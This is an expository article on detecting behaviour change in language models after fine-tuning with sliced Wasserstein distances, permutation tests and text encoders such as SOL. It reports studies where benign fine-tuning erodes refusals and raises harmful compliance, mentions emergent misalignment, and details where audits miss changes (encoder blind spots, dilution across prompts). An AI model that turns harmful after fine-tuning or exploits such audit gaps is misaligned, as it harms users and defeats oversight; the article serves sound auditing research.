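# Sliced and projection-based Wasserstein distances for detecting behaviour change after fine-tuning

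## Comparing a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning

Sliced and projection-based Wasserstein distances measure how far apart two collections of points are in a high-dimensional space. Each projects the points onto a line and compares the two sets of coordinates. The sliced distance averages the result over lines in every direction, while other versions use the single line along which the collections differ most. The idea came out of computer graphics in 2011, as Nguyen recounts in *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (2025), and has since spread through statistics and machine learning. These distances could be used to check whether fine-tuning has changed a language model's outputs in unintended ways.

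Developers usually build a language model for a particular job by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of that job. The model before this step is the baseline model, and the model after it is the fine-tuned model. Either model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text and the software running it picks among these at random. Sampling settings such as the temperature control how random the choice is. A model's output distribution gives the probability of each possible output for a specified set of prompts and sampling settings.

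There are too many possible texts to write that distribution down, so an auditor works from samples. The auditor gives both models the same prompts, collects n outputs from each, and tests whether the two sets could plausibly have come from one distribution. The auditor may be the developer or a regulator. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) describe a regulator who certified the baseline model and can access later versions only through an API.

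### Change outside the trained task

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks. The usual objective raises the probability of the target answers in the training examples and contains no term for behaviour on other prompts, so that behaviour often changes too.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed early on, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that fine-tuning on benign data can make a model's answers more harmful, though the models they tested are now old. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, thirty for each of eleven kinds of use that Meta or OpenAI prohibited, and gave them to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. After one pass over Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, the rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%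 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Dolly, another benign dataset, gave somewhat smaller rises. Qi and colleagues suggested two causes without deciding between them: the model may forget its safety training as it learns new material, or training for helpfulness may conflict with training for harmlessness.

Qi and colleagues kept the system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes the user's message) the same before and after fine-tuning. This matters because even before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo had a harmfulness rate of 5.5% with Alpaca's system prompt and 4.5% with Dolly's. The damage from fine-tuning was consistently worse for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for the other categories. A change confined to a few kinds of prompt is easy to miss in an average over all of them.

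Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same fragility with less data in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned safety-trained models on only 100 benign examples. The attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer) rose from near zero to 85.7% in the worst case, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by only about 10%. A developer who checked only the science questions would have had little warning of the loss of safety.

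Researchers still disagree about why fine-tuning breaks refusals. A common explanation is that a minority of training examples have gradients (the weight changes they produce) that conflict with safety training. Guo and colleagues compared high-conflict, low-conflict and random subsets, and all three broke refusals to a similar degree. They argue instead that fine-tuning disturbs the last layers, which turn an internal representation of harm into a refusal, and leaves the representation itself largely intact. Consistent with this, starting the model's answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys other proposed causes, including safety training that affects only the first few words of an answer, and similarity between the fine-tuning data and the alignment data. Narrow fine-tuning can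 also produce bad behaviour on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Both groups had a list of harmful requests and a judge to grade the answers. Comparing whole output distributions is attractive when the auditor has no such list, because it can in principle reveal any kind of difference. But fine-tuning is meant to change something, so a test for any difference will pick up the intended change of tone or format along with the unintended one.

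### Two-sample tests and shuffled labels

Two samples differ even when they come from the same model. An auditor therefore needs a two-sample test, which is a rule for deciding from the samples whether the distributions behind them differ. The test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the two distributions are the same, and computes a statistic, here a distance between the samples. If the statistic exceeds a threshold, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis and reports a change.

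The false positive rate is how often the test reports a change when there is none, and power is how often it detects a real change. Auditors commonly fix the false positive rate at 5% and then seek as much power as possible.

The threshold is hard to set because it depends on how the distance behaves when nothing has changed, and nobody has a formula for that for vectors that represent text. A permutation test gets the threshold from the data. The auditor computes the distance between the two samples, pools all the outputs, shuffles the labels showing which model produced each one, and computes the distance again. With 199 shuffles, for example, the auditor has 200 distances, including the original. The p-value is the share of these 200 that equal or exceed the original distance. If the original is among the ten largest, the p-value is at most 0.05 and the auditor rejects the null hypothesis.

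The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every reordering of the samples has the same joint distribution. If the null hypothesis holds and the outputs are independent draws, the original labelling is equally likely to take any rank among the 200 labellings. Its chance of landing in the top ten is therefore 10 in 200, or exactly 5%, and ties can only lower it. The argument doesn't require large samples, normally distributed data or a small number of dimensions. Tran and Schreuder (2025) checked it by simulation in *Minimax-Optimal Two-Sample Test with Sliced Wasserstein*, with 2,000 repetitions and two samples of 50 points from the same 60-dimensional normal distribution. Their false positive rates were between 4.8% and 5.0%.

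The guarantee has three conditions, though. The original labelling must count as one of the shuffles, as Hemerik and Goeman (2014) prove in *Exact testing with random permutations*. The auditor must also fix the statistic before seeing the data, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies; trying several distances and keeping the most striking one voids the 5% guarantee. Finally, the null hypothesis must be that there is no difference at all. If the auditor wants to ignore differences up to some tolerance, the labels carry a little information even when the null hypothesis is true, and plain shuffling no longer controls the error.

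When both models answer the same fixed prompts, a permutation test should swap model labels only within each prompt. If the models are identical, the two answers to any one prompt are exchangeable. The pooled outputs are still not fully exchangeable, because an answer about malware and an answer about cooking follow different distributions. The same reasoning applies to this restricted test as to an ordinary permutation test. *Measuring Evidence against Exchangeability and Group Invariance with E-values* (2023) describes the wider family that permutation tests belong to, in which another group of rearrangements can replace the full set of shuffles.

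### The Wasserstein distance

A permutation test works with any statistic, but it has little power if the statistic is poorly chosen. For instance, comparing averages can miss that a model has become more cautious on some prompts and more reckless on others. The Wasserstein distance compares the whole distributions instead.

It goes back to a problem that Gaspard Monge posed in 1781: how to move a pile of sand into a ditch of the same volume with the least effort. Think of one distribution as the pile and the other as the ditch. A plan for the move has to say how much goes from each place to each other place, and the mathematical name for such a plan is a coupling. Formally, a coupling of distributions P and Q is a joint distribution of a pair (X, Y) in which X on its own has distribution P and Y on its own has distribution Q. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest coupling:

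W1(P, Q) = min E‖X − Y‖

W2(P, Q) = min √(E‖X − Y‖²)

Here ‖X − Y‖ is the straight-line distance, E is the average over the coupling, and the minimum is over all couplings. W1 uses distance and W2 uses squared distance, so W2 gives more weight to a few long moves. For two samples of n points each, some one-to-one matching always achieves the minimum.

With points on a line the cheapest matching is easy to find: sort both samples and match smallest with smallest, second with second, and so on up. The proof that Nguyen gives is a swapping argument. Take points at 1 and 2 that have to move to 3 and 4. The crossed matching (1 to 4, 2 to 3) has squared costs of 9 and 1, which sum to 10; the ordered one (1 to 3, 2 to 4) has 4 and 4, which sum to 8. With plain distances the two tie at 4. Uncrossing a pair never raises the cost, so an auditor can uncross pairs until everything is in order. Writing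 x(i) and y(i) for the i-th smallest values,

W1 = (1/n) Σ |x(i) − y(i)|

W2 = √( (1/n) Σ (x(i) − y(i))² )

For whole distributions, the formulas match quantiles instead of ranks, pairing the median with the median and the 90th percentile with the 90th percentile. They then average the gaps (or their squares) over all quantile levels from 0 to 1. W1 also equals the area between the two cumulative distribution curves, as Chewi, Niles-Weed and Rigollet (2024) prove in *Statistical Optimal Transport*.

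Suppose four outputs of the baseline model get toxicity scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four outputs of the fine-tuned model get 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. Sorting each set and pairing the scores in order gives gaps of 0, 0, 0 and 0.5. The single outlier makes W1 equal to 0.5/4 = 0.125 and W2 equal to √(0.25/4) = 0.25, which is twice as large.

A permutation test on these eight scores finds no evidence of a change for the worse, despite the apparent one. The scores can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways. In every split, one group contains the 0.9, and sorting matches it with the other group's highest score, which is at most 0.4. That gap alone contributes at least 0.125 to W1, so all 70 splits reach or exceed the observed distance and the p-value is 1. With only one high score among the eight, we cannot tell which model is more likely to produce such scores.

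### Why the full distance fails in high dimensions

A single score leaves out most of what a text contains. An auditor can keep more by using an encoder, a fixed model that turns each text into a vector of d numbers, where d is often in the hundreds. The Wasserstein distance is defined the same way for these vectors, but it can't be computed by sorting, because points in many dimensions have no natural order. The standard method is slower, and Nguyen reports that its running time grows as n³ log n, compared with n log n on a line.

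The statistical problem is worse, because the auditor wants the distance between two output distributions but computes the distance between two samples. The gap between these distances shrinks roughly as n^(−1/2) in one dimension, where n is the sample size, but generally only as n^(−1/d) in d ≥ 3 dimensions.

Chewi and colleagues explain the exponent using a uniform distribution on a d-dimensional unit cube. If the cube is divided into 2n equal small cubes, a sample of n points can occupy at most n of them, so at least half are empty. These empty cubes hold at least half of the true distribution. Turning the sample into the distribution therefore requires moving at least half of the mass a distance comparable to the side of a small cube, which is (2n)^(−1/d). When d is large, this side hardly shrinks as n grows.

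If an auditor goes from 100 samples per model to 10,000, the typical error in the estimated Wasserstein distance falls by 90% in one dimension and by 37% in 10 dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a common size for text encoders, the n^(−1/d) rate gives a fall of only 0.6%. Statisticians call this problem the curse of dimensionality. The rates are worst-case, and vectors of real text surely do not fill their space evenly, so the error should fall faster in practice. Chewi and colleagues also prove faster rates for smooth distributions, but the gain is small unless the smoothness is comparable to the dimension.

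A permutation test still holds its false positive rate at 5% under these conditions, but it loses power because the distance between two samples from the same model is already large and a real change adds little to it. Chewi and colleagues conclude that two-sample tests with the full Wasserstein distance need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension. They attribute this to the test spreading its power over every conceivable kind of difference. A test of averages detects only one kind of difference but is very sensitive to it.

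An estimate can avoid the curse of dimensionality if we give up some generality. *Estimation of Wasserstein distances in the Spiked Transport Model* (Niles-Weed and Rigollet, 2019) shows that this is possible when two distributions differ only within a few dimensions of the space and the estimate exploits that. However, Niles-Weed and Rigollet conjecture that no method that runs in reasonable time can get the full benefit, because finding the right dimensions is hard. The simplest approach is to project onto lines, which restores the sorting formula and the faster rate for any line the auditor fixes in advance.

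To compare a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning, an auditor represents each output as a vector, projects the vectors onto one or more directions, and measures the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of coordinates. The auditor then calibrates the measurement, by shuffling the before and after labels or by some other means, to learn how large a distance arises when nothing has changed. After calibration, the auditor can ask what the difference consists of and whether anyone intended it.

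## Turning generated text into vectors

Every later step of the comparison uses only the encoder's vectors, so if the encoder maps a harmless answer and a subtly dangerous one to the same point, no projection direction or distance can separate them.

Encoding can hide a difference between two models but cannot create one, because models with the same output distribution also have the same distribution of vectors, whatever the encoder. A permutation test therefore keeps its 5% false positive rate with any encoder that the auditor fixes in advance, and a poor choice only reduces the test's power. As Franca and Tong point out in *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), for a broad family of measures of difference, the value computed on representations can never exceed the value for the texts. So a significant distance is evidence of a change, but a small one may only mean that the encoder discarded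 the information that would reveal a change.

### The last state, the mean and the whole cloud

The usual encoders are transformers, the kind of network used in current language models. A transformer cuts a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Auditors would normally take the hidden states from the final layer. Each one depends on the whole text in a bidirectional transformer such as BERT, but only on its own token and the tokens before it in a causal transformer such as GPT-2. A text of 300 tokens gives 300 vectors, and the auditor can keep the last one, average them, or keep them all as a cloud of points.

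The last state is a natural choice for a causal transformer because it is the only one that depends on the whole text. In principle, it also loses no information about the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that the map from texts to last states is injective, meaning that different texts always get different states. The result holds with probability one for a causal transformer with smooth components, random initial weights and any finite number of ordinary training steps. For any two different texts, the squared distance between their last states is a real-analytic function of the weights, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. The proof rules out the first case by constructing weights that give the two texts different states. If the initial weights are drawn from a continuous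 distribution, the trained weights also have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, so the result still holds after training. An engineer could still force a collision by giving two tokens identical embeddings. Nikolaou and colleagues made about 5 billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts and found no collision in any model they tried.

For an auditor, though, injectivity is a weak property, because it guarantees that two states differ, but not by how much. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts lay 0.001 apart at the first layer and 0.62 apart at the last. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) measured how far the states move per differing token and found that, for the hardest pairs, this distance shrinks as prompts get longer. He saw no collisions at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. One harmful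 sentence in a long answer may well shift the last state by less than the ordinary variation between answers. The state would still contain the information, but a test might need an impractical number of samples to detect it.

*On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows that a score based on GPT-2's last state can largely miss gibberish at the start or in the middle of a text. The paper tests *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), a popular score for how closely generated text resembles human text. MAUVE takes one vector per text, sorts the vectors of both samples into clusters, and compares how often each sample falls into each cluster, with 1 as a perfect match. He and colleagues took 1,000 Wikipedia passages of about 256 tokens and replaced ten consecutive tokens in each with random ones. With GPT-2's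 last state as the vector, this lowered the score by 1.3% when the random tokens were at the start, 6.5% in the middle and 99.4% at the end. With RoBERTa, a bidirectional encoder, the drop was about 90% or more in all three places. The difference is probably because GPT-2 attends mostly to nearby tokens.

Mean pooling averages a text's hidden states, giving every position the same weight. It discards the shape of the cloud these states form. Suppose an encoder gives one number per token, text A's two tokens are at −1 and 1, and text B's are at −3 and 3. Both means are 0, so if the baseline model always wrote A and the fine-tuned model always wrote B, mean pooling would produce two identical samples, and every distance between them would be zero. The Wasserstein distance between the two token clouds is 2, because sorting matches −1 with −3 and 1 with 3, and each pair is 2 apart.

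How often this happens with real text depends on the encoder. In *Why Mean Pooling Works*, Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026) gave each pair of texts a score from 0 to 1 that is high when the means are close and the spreads differ. Over 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the average was 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE, an encoder made from BERT by contrastive training (which pulls related texts together and pushes unrelated ones apart). Most of the contrastively trained encoders scored lower than the models they were made from, though one rose from 0.242 to 0.313. The low-scoring encoders place all the tokens of a text close together, so averaging loses little information about spread, but these encoders may have discarded that information earlier.

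### SOL: projecting each text twice

Keeping the whole cloud avoids both problems but takes much more computation. Each text is now a distribution of points, and a model's output distribution is a distribution over these distributions. The Wasserstein distance between two models is still well defined if the distance between two texts is the Wasserstein distance between their clouds. Comparing 5,000 texts from each model then requires solving 25 million transport problems, one for each pair of clouds, in a thousand dimensions or more.

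Piening and Beinert proposed a cheaper substitute in *Slicing Wasserstein Over Wasserstein Via Functional Optimal Transport* (2025), the double-sliced Wasserstein distance. Kornhardt, Piening and colleagues (2026), in *SOL*, applied it to language; the name stands for "sliced optimal transport for language". They compare generated text with human text, but an auditor could put the baseline model's outputs in place of the human text. The computation has four steps:

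1. The encoder turns each text into a cloud of hidden states, all with equal weight.
2. The auditor draws a random direction ξ and projects every state onto it. Sorting a text's projected states gives its quantile function q(s), the value below which a share s of the text's tokens lie.
3. The auditor draws a random smooth curve g on the interval from 0 to 1, multiplies it by q and integrates. Each text is now a single number.
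4. The auditor sorts the numbers from each model and computes W2 between the two samples, then repeats this for many directions and curves and averages the squares.

In symbols, for a text x and output distributions P and Q,

M(x) = ∫₀¹ q(s) g(s) ds

SOL(P, Q)² = d · E[ W2²(M(P), M(Q)) ]

where M(P) is the distribution of M(x) when x comes from P, and E is the average over ξ and g. The factor d makes up for the fact that a random projection keeps on average only 1/d of a vector's squared length.

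The second projection recovers what mean pooling loses. If g is 1 everywhere, the integral is the average of the projected states, which is the projection of the mean, so texts A and B both get 0. Now let g be −1 on the lower half of the interval and 1 on the upper half. Text A has q = −1 on the lower half and 1 on the upper half, so M(A) = 1. Text B has q = −3 and 3 on the same halves, so M(B) = 3. The random curves in SOL are smoother than this step function, but most of them capture the spread in the same way.

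Kornhardt and colleagues prove that, for distributions that put equal weight on finitely many texts, SOL is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The proof assumes that the encoder's last-state map is injective and that the random curves can come arbitrarily close to any square-integrable function. The central step is to show that two texts with the same cloud are identical. Suppose texts x and y have the same cloud. Each state in a cloud is the last state of a different opening stretch of the text, so by injectivity the states are distinct, and x and y have the same length. The last state of x must also appear in the cloud of y, say at position j. By injectivity, x equals the first j tokens of y, and since the lengths agree, x equals y.

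That argument needs states that depend only on earlier tokens, so it does not apply to Dream, the 7-billion-parameter bidirectional model that Kornhardt and colleagues recommend as the encoder. They also note that the guarantee is for the exact distance, and that an estimate from finitely many slices can be zero even when the distributions differ.

For the estimate they prove an error bound. Write DSW for SOL without the factor √d, n for the number of texts from each model, and K and L for the numbers of random directions and curves. Then

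E|estimate − DSW| ≤ √8 · R√m₂ / n^(1/4) + 2R · (m₂²/K + m₄/L)^(1/4)

Here R is the radius of a ball around the origin that contains all the hidden states, and m₂ and m₄ are the averages of the second and fourth powers of the length of g. The exponents don't depend on the dimension, unlike in the n^(−1/d) rate for the full Wasserstein distance. The rate is still slow, since halving the first term takes 16 times as many texts. The bound guarantees convergence but is far too loose to use as an error bar. With 5,000 texts, 1,024 directions and 1,024 curves of the kind SOL uses, the right-hand side is about 0.8R, while DSW can never exceed 2R.

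Measured errors are much smaller. For GPT-2 Large, whose states have 1,280 dimensions, the estimates stabilised at around 1,024 directions and curves. For Dream, with 3,584 dimensions, Kornhardt and colleagues used 8,192 of each. With up to about 5,000 texts, the choice of texts caused more variation than the choice of slices.

The computing time is also modest. For 5,000 texts on one consumer graphics card, computing the hidden states took 71 seconds with GPT-2 Large and 376 seconds with Dream. Computing the distance then took about 1 second with 1,024 slices of each kind and 19 seconds with 8,192. A permutation test computes the hidden states once and repeats only the distance calculation, so 199 shuffles would take a few minutes with 1,024 slices and about an hour with 8,192. Reusing each text's projected numbers would reduce this time.

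Instead of slicing by quantile functions, *Vertical Sliced Wasserstein Distances for Meta-Measures* (2026) replaces each cloud with the average of a continuous test function over its points, and proves that the resulting distance is also a true metric.

### What SOL has detected so far

The clearest result concerns mode collapse, in which a model produces the same few texts over and over. Generative perplexity is the standard check for generators whose probabilities nobody can compute. It measures how unlikely the text is under a fixed reference model, and lower is better. Kornhardt and colleagues gradually replaced 3,000 passages of web text with copies of a single passage. Generative perplexity improved from 14.1 to 8.9, and the variety of tokens within each text, the usual companion check, stayed constant, while SOL rose sharply.

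Generative perplexity fails because a generator can lower it just by becoming less varied. Its logarithm is the generator's entropy plus the generator's divergence from the reference model, all divided by text length. Franca and Tong show that a generator gets the best possible score by always producing the reference model's most likely text. They also built a generator that always outputs the 400 most common tokens in order, and it scored 19.6, slightly better than a trained model's 20.7. Any average of scores given to individual texts has this weakness, including the average grade from a human or AI judge, but comparing whole distributions avoids it.

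With Dream as the encoder, held-out human text was 2.07 from other human text, while text from an autoregressive model (one that writes token by token) was 22.2 away. Sampling noise alone produces roughly the first figure, so the second shows a clear difference. But this small model, trained from scratch, probably differs from human writers far more than a fine-tuned model differs from its baseline. The result is therefore little evidence of how well SOL would detect the smaller change.

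SOL's scores also correlated with human judgments. The original MAUVE study had asked human raters to compare texts from eight GPT-2 set-ups, and Kornhardt and colleagues reused those judgments. They ranked the set-ups by how human-like the texts seemed and computed the worst-case rank correlation within the noise. With GPT-2 Large as the encoder, SOL reached 0.881 and MAUVE 0.857. This is the smallest possible gap with eight set-ups and no ties, equal to swapping two neighbours in the ranking. The difference was more convincing with Dream, where SOL reached 0.952 and MAUVE 0.881. The two scores tied at 0.762 on how interesting the texts were.

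Kornhardt and colleagues compared SOL, which uses the whole cloud, with a version based on the mean. They damaged texts in ten ways and divided each distance by its value for undamaged text. SOL rose more than the mean-based version in nine of the ten. When they shuffled selected words, SOL rose to 15.75 times its clean value and the mean-based version to 10.66 times. When they duplicated and deleted passages, the mean-based version rose slightly more, to 8.83 times against 8.62. The cloud is better for detecting changes in word order and organisation, but the mean is a strong baseline, and an auditor who can store only one vector per text loses less than the toy example suggests.

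A causal encoder gives the cloud a positional bias. An early edit alters every later hidden state, so early changes affect the cloud more than late ones. With OLMo-2, a causal encoder, shuffling a fifth of the tokens in the first 5% of each text raised SOL from 0.87 to 2.05, while the same shuffling in the last 5% raised it only to 0.91. With Dream, shuffling either part had about the same effect, which is a main reason Kornhardt and colleagues prefer it. The causal bias might help with detecting refusals, which usually show in the opening words of an answer.

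*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports that MAUVE rises with model size, in line with human ratings, and falls as texts get longer and worse. But because MAUVE relies on clustering, its value depends on the number of texts and clusters. Franca and Tong scored the same generators with 128 texts and with 1,024. Every generator scored better with 128, and one ranked fourth with 128 but eighth with 1,024. This matters less in a permutation test, because every shuffle uses the same number of texts and clusters. MAUVE's bias towards the end of the text is a greater worry. Kornhardt and colleagues reweighted one generator's outputs so that the final tokens were as frequent as in human text, without altering any text, and its MAUVE score rose from 0.492 to 0.591.

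MAUVE is also less responsive to small changes, which a detector of behaviour change has to pick up. When Kornhardt and colleagues shuffled 1% of the words in each document, MAUVE fell from 0.9702 to 0.9701, whereas squared SOL with GPT-2 Large rose by 46%.

These experiments are all about text quality. None tests for a safety-relevant change after fine-tuning, such as a model beginning to comply with harmful requests in fluent, well-organised prose. Such a change is harder to detect than shuffled words or endless repetition, so these results don't show that SOL would detect it.

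### Choosing the encoder

The choice of encoder matters more than the distance formula, at least for ranking models. Franca and Tong ranked 16 text generators with four distances and five encoders. With any one encoder, the four distances gave nearly the same ranking (average rank correlation 0.970), but changing the encoder moved one model from second place to ninth. Kornhardt and colleagues' results show similar reversals. With GPT-2 Large or OLMo-2 as the encoder, one diffusion model (which writes a whole text by repeated refinement) was closer to human text than the autoregressive model, but with Dream it was further away.

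An encoder's training determines which texts it places far apart. Contrastive encoders learn to keep paraphrases together, and they react little to small changes in wording. The 1% shuffle raised squared SOL by 46% with GPT-2 Large, but by only 2% to 6% with the contrastive encoders GTE, E5 and BGE. Hara and colleagues found that averaging does almost no harm with GTE. This seems to be partly because GTE has already removed much of the detail.

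Kornhardt and colleagues count this insensitivity as a defect, and for measuring text quality it is. It may help an auditor looking for unintended behaviour, though, because intended changes in tone and format are less likely to obscure unintended changes if the encoder ignores them. The risk is that the encoder also misses the unintended changes. An encoder trained to match documents by topic could place a refusal to explain phishing quite near a set of phishing instructions, since both are about phishing. Clustering the embeddings can also miss changes. According to *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation* (2022), clusters are sensitive to damaged syntax and coherence but not to several kinds of surface change.

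Before the audit, it is sensible to test the encoder by mixing a known number of bad answers into a sample of baseline outputs and checking whether the distance rises above its usual noise. If the distance doesn't rise when 5% of the answers comply outright with harmful requests, the encoder is unsuitable for the audit, however well it does on standard benchmarks. An auditor who knows which behaviour to watch can also use a behaviour score instead of a general encoder. As with the distance, the auditor has to choose the encoder before seeing the real data.

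### Outputs with and without their prompts

An auditor must also decide whether to give the encoder the prompt along with the answer. The simplest method pools all of a model's answers without their prompts, which can hide a change completely. Suppose one prompt asks for malware and another asks for a spreadsheet macro. The baseline model answers the first with "I can't help with that" and the second with "Sure, the file is attached". The fine-tuned model swaps these answers. Both pools contain the same two answers, so every distance between the pools is zero. Real answers usually contain clues to the question, so the change is seldom hidden completely, but short or formulaic answers are common in cases where a model might refuse.

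If the auditor encodes each prompt together with its answer, and the encoder is injective, the two samples have the same distribution only when the models behave alike on every prompt. But differences between prompts then add a lot of variation unrelated to the models. With a causal encoder, one compromise is to feed in both the prompt and the answer but keep only the answer's hidden states, which still depend on the prompt. When Kornhardt and colleagues scored continuations of a given opening, they removed the 35-token opening from both samples before encoding.

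They found that prompting can change which sampling method comes closer to human text. They compared two ways of sampling from GPT-2 XL: drawing from the full next-token distribution, and drawing only from the most likely tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. When the model continued real openings, the restricted method was closer to human text, with a SOL of 0.27 against 0.51. Without a prompt, the full distribution was closer, at 0.84 against 0.91. An auditor who tests a model without realistic prompts may therefore draw the wrong conclusion about how it behaves with them.

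Keeping prompts and answers together does not prevent dilution. If fine-tuning changes the answers to only 1% of the prompts, W1 over the whole set is at most 1% of its value on those prompts, because the other answers don't have to move. W2 is at most 10% of its value there, because the 1% applies to the squared distance. The uneven damage that Qi and colleagues found across categories of request would be diluted in the same way. Testing each category separately restores the full effect size, but each test then has fewer outputs, and the auditor has to correct for running several tests.

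## Why one-dimensional projections determine a distribution

After choosing an encoder, the auditor has two distributions of vectors in d dimensions, P and Q, and wants to know whether they are the same. Projecting onto one line keeps a single number per vector and discards everything perpendicular to the line, but the projections onto all lines are together enough to tell. Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that P and Q are equal exactly when their projections onto every line through the origin are equal.

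The short modern proof uses the characteristic function, which for a random vector X with distribution P is

φ_P(ξ) = E exp(i ξ·X)

Here ξ is any vector of d numbers, ξ·X is the dot product and i is the square root of −1. By a standard theorem, two distributions with the same characteristic function are equal. Now write ξ as tθ, where θ is a direction (a unit vector) and t is a number:

φ_P(tθ) = E exp(i t (θ·X))

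The right-hand side depends on X only through θ·X, the coordinate of X along θ, so it is the characteristic function of the projection, evaluated at t. If P and Q have the same projection along θ, then φ_P and φ_Q agree at every point on the line through the origin in that direction. Every ξ lies on such a line, so if all the projections agree, φ_P and φ_Q agree everywhere and P = Q. Conversely, if P = Q, all their projections agree.

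*Support theorems for the Radon transform and Cramér-Wold theorems* (Boman and Lindskog, 2018) states the theorem in an equivalent form that is closer to what an auditor does. A distribution is determined by the probabilities of all half-spaces, which are the regions on one side of a flat boundary. So if two models differ at all in the encoder's space, one model's outputs exceed some cut-off on some linear score more often than the other's.

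Boman and Lindskog also connect the Cramér–Wold theorem to the Radon transform, which turns a density into its integrals over all hyperplanes. The density at p of the projection onto θ is the integral of the original density over the hyperplane θ·x = p. The theorem is therefore equivalent to the statement that different distributions have different Radon transforms. CT scanners rely on the two-dimensional case to reconstruct a slice of the body from X-ray measurements along lines.

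### Why the coordinates alone are not enough

Checking each coordinate separately can miss a change in how the coordinates vary together. Suppose the coordinates are two behaviour scores, one measuring how confident an answer sounds and the other how accurate it is, and that they are jointly Gaussian, each with mean 0 and variance 1. If fine-tuning changes their correlation from 0.8 to −0.8, confident answers, which tended to be right in the baseline model, now tend to be wrong. Each score on its own has the same distribution as before, so no test on a single score can detect the change.

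The two distributions differ along oblique directions. Along a direction at angle a to the first axis, the variance is 1 + 0.8 sin 2a for the baseline model and 1 − 0.8 sin 2a for the fine-tuned model. At 45 degrees these are 1.8 and 0.2, which give standard deviations of 1.34 and 0.45. W2 between two Gaussians on a line with the same mean is the difference of their standard deviations, so it is 0.89 at 45 degrees and 0 along either axis.

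### One random direction is enough in principle

The projections in this example agree only along the two axes, and a random direction has zero probability of being either of them. Cuesta-Albertos, Fraiman and Ransford proved a more general result in 2007, which *Two statistical problems for multivariate mixture distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2025) restates. If P and Q differ, the moments m_n = E‖X‖ⁿ of P are all finite, and the sum of m_n^(−1/n) over all n is infinite, then a single random direction distinguishes P from Q with probability one.

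The moment condition rules out distributions with very heavy tails, such as the log-normal. It holds for Gaussians and for any bounded distribution. If no vector is longer than R, then m_n is at most Rⁿ, so each term of the sum is at least 1/R and the sum diverges. The condition holds for encoded text because a model with a maximum output length can produce only finitely many texts, so the lengths of their vectors are bounded.

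A proof by Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik (2026), in *Weak Convergence from Projections Along a Positive-Measure Set of Directions*, of a closely related result shows where the randomness helps. Let X have distribution P and Y have distribution Q, and for each whole number m consider

r_m(t) = E(t·X)^m − E(t·Y)^m

Each r_m(t) is a polynomial in the coordinates of t. In the example of confidence and accuracy, r_2(t) = 3.2 t₁t₂, which is zero only on the axes. In general, a polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set with no volume. So if the projections agreed on a set of directions with positive probability, every r_m would be zero everywhere, and P and Q would have the same moments. The moment condition then implies P = Q.

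The argument is simpler for finitely many texts. A direction gives two different vectors x and y the same coordinate only if it is perpendicular to x − y, which has probability zero for a random direction. Because there are finitely many pairs of vectors, a random direction almost surely gives each vector its own coordinate, so the projection retains the whole distribution. But these coordinates can be extremely close together, just as the last hidden states of a causal transformer can be. Cholaquidis and Hernández-Banadik call their theorem a qualitative criterion, not a procedure for finite samples.

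### Fixed sets of lines

An auditor might prefer to use the same fixed list of lines for every audit. Projections onto a finite list of lines can determine a distribution if it belongs to a known family. *A Cramér–Wold Theorem for Elliptical Distributions* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2023) proves this for elliptical distributions. These include the Gaussian and the multivariate t, and their surfaces of equal density are typically ellipsoids. In the plane, any three distinct lines are enough. In d dimensions, the minimum is (d² + d)/2 suitably chosen lines.

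Two Gaussians with the same mean but different covariance matrices Σ₁ and Σ₂ have the same projection along x exactly when xᵀ(Σ₁ − Σ₂)x = 0. Each line therefore gives one linear equation in the entries of Σ₁ − Σ₂, a symmetric d × d matrix with (d² + d)/2 free entries. With fewer lines than that, some nonzero difference satisfies every equation, so some pair of different Gaussians has the same projection along every line. In 768 dimensions, distinguishing all such pairs takes at least 295,296 lines.

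Text vectors are unlikely to follow an elliptical distribution, since refusals and ordinary answers may well form separate clusters. A mixture of Gaussians, one for each cluster, is a more plausible model. *A Cramér-Wold Theorem for Mixtures* (Fraiman, Moreno and Ransford, 2024) shows that if P and Q are each mixtures of m Gaussians, (2m − 1)(d² + d − 2)/2 + 1 lines are enough to distinguish them, provided that every subset of (d² + d)/2 of those lines is enough to identify a single Gaussian. Lines drawn at random satisfy this condition with probability one. If P and Q differ, then P − Q is a combination of at most 2m distinct Gaussians. Any two of these have the same projection on at most (d² + d − 2)/2 of the lines. Each Gaussian is compared with at most 2m − 1 others, so on at least one line its projection differs from all of theirs. Distinct Gaussians on a line cannot cancel one another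 out, so P and Q must differ on that line. With ten clusters in 768 dimensions, the formula gives about 5.6 million lines.

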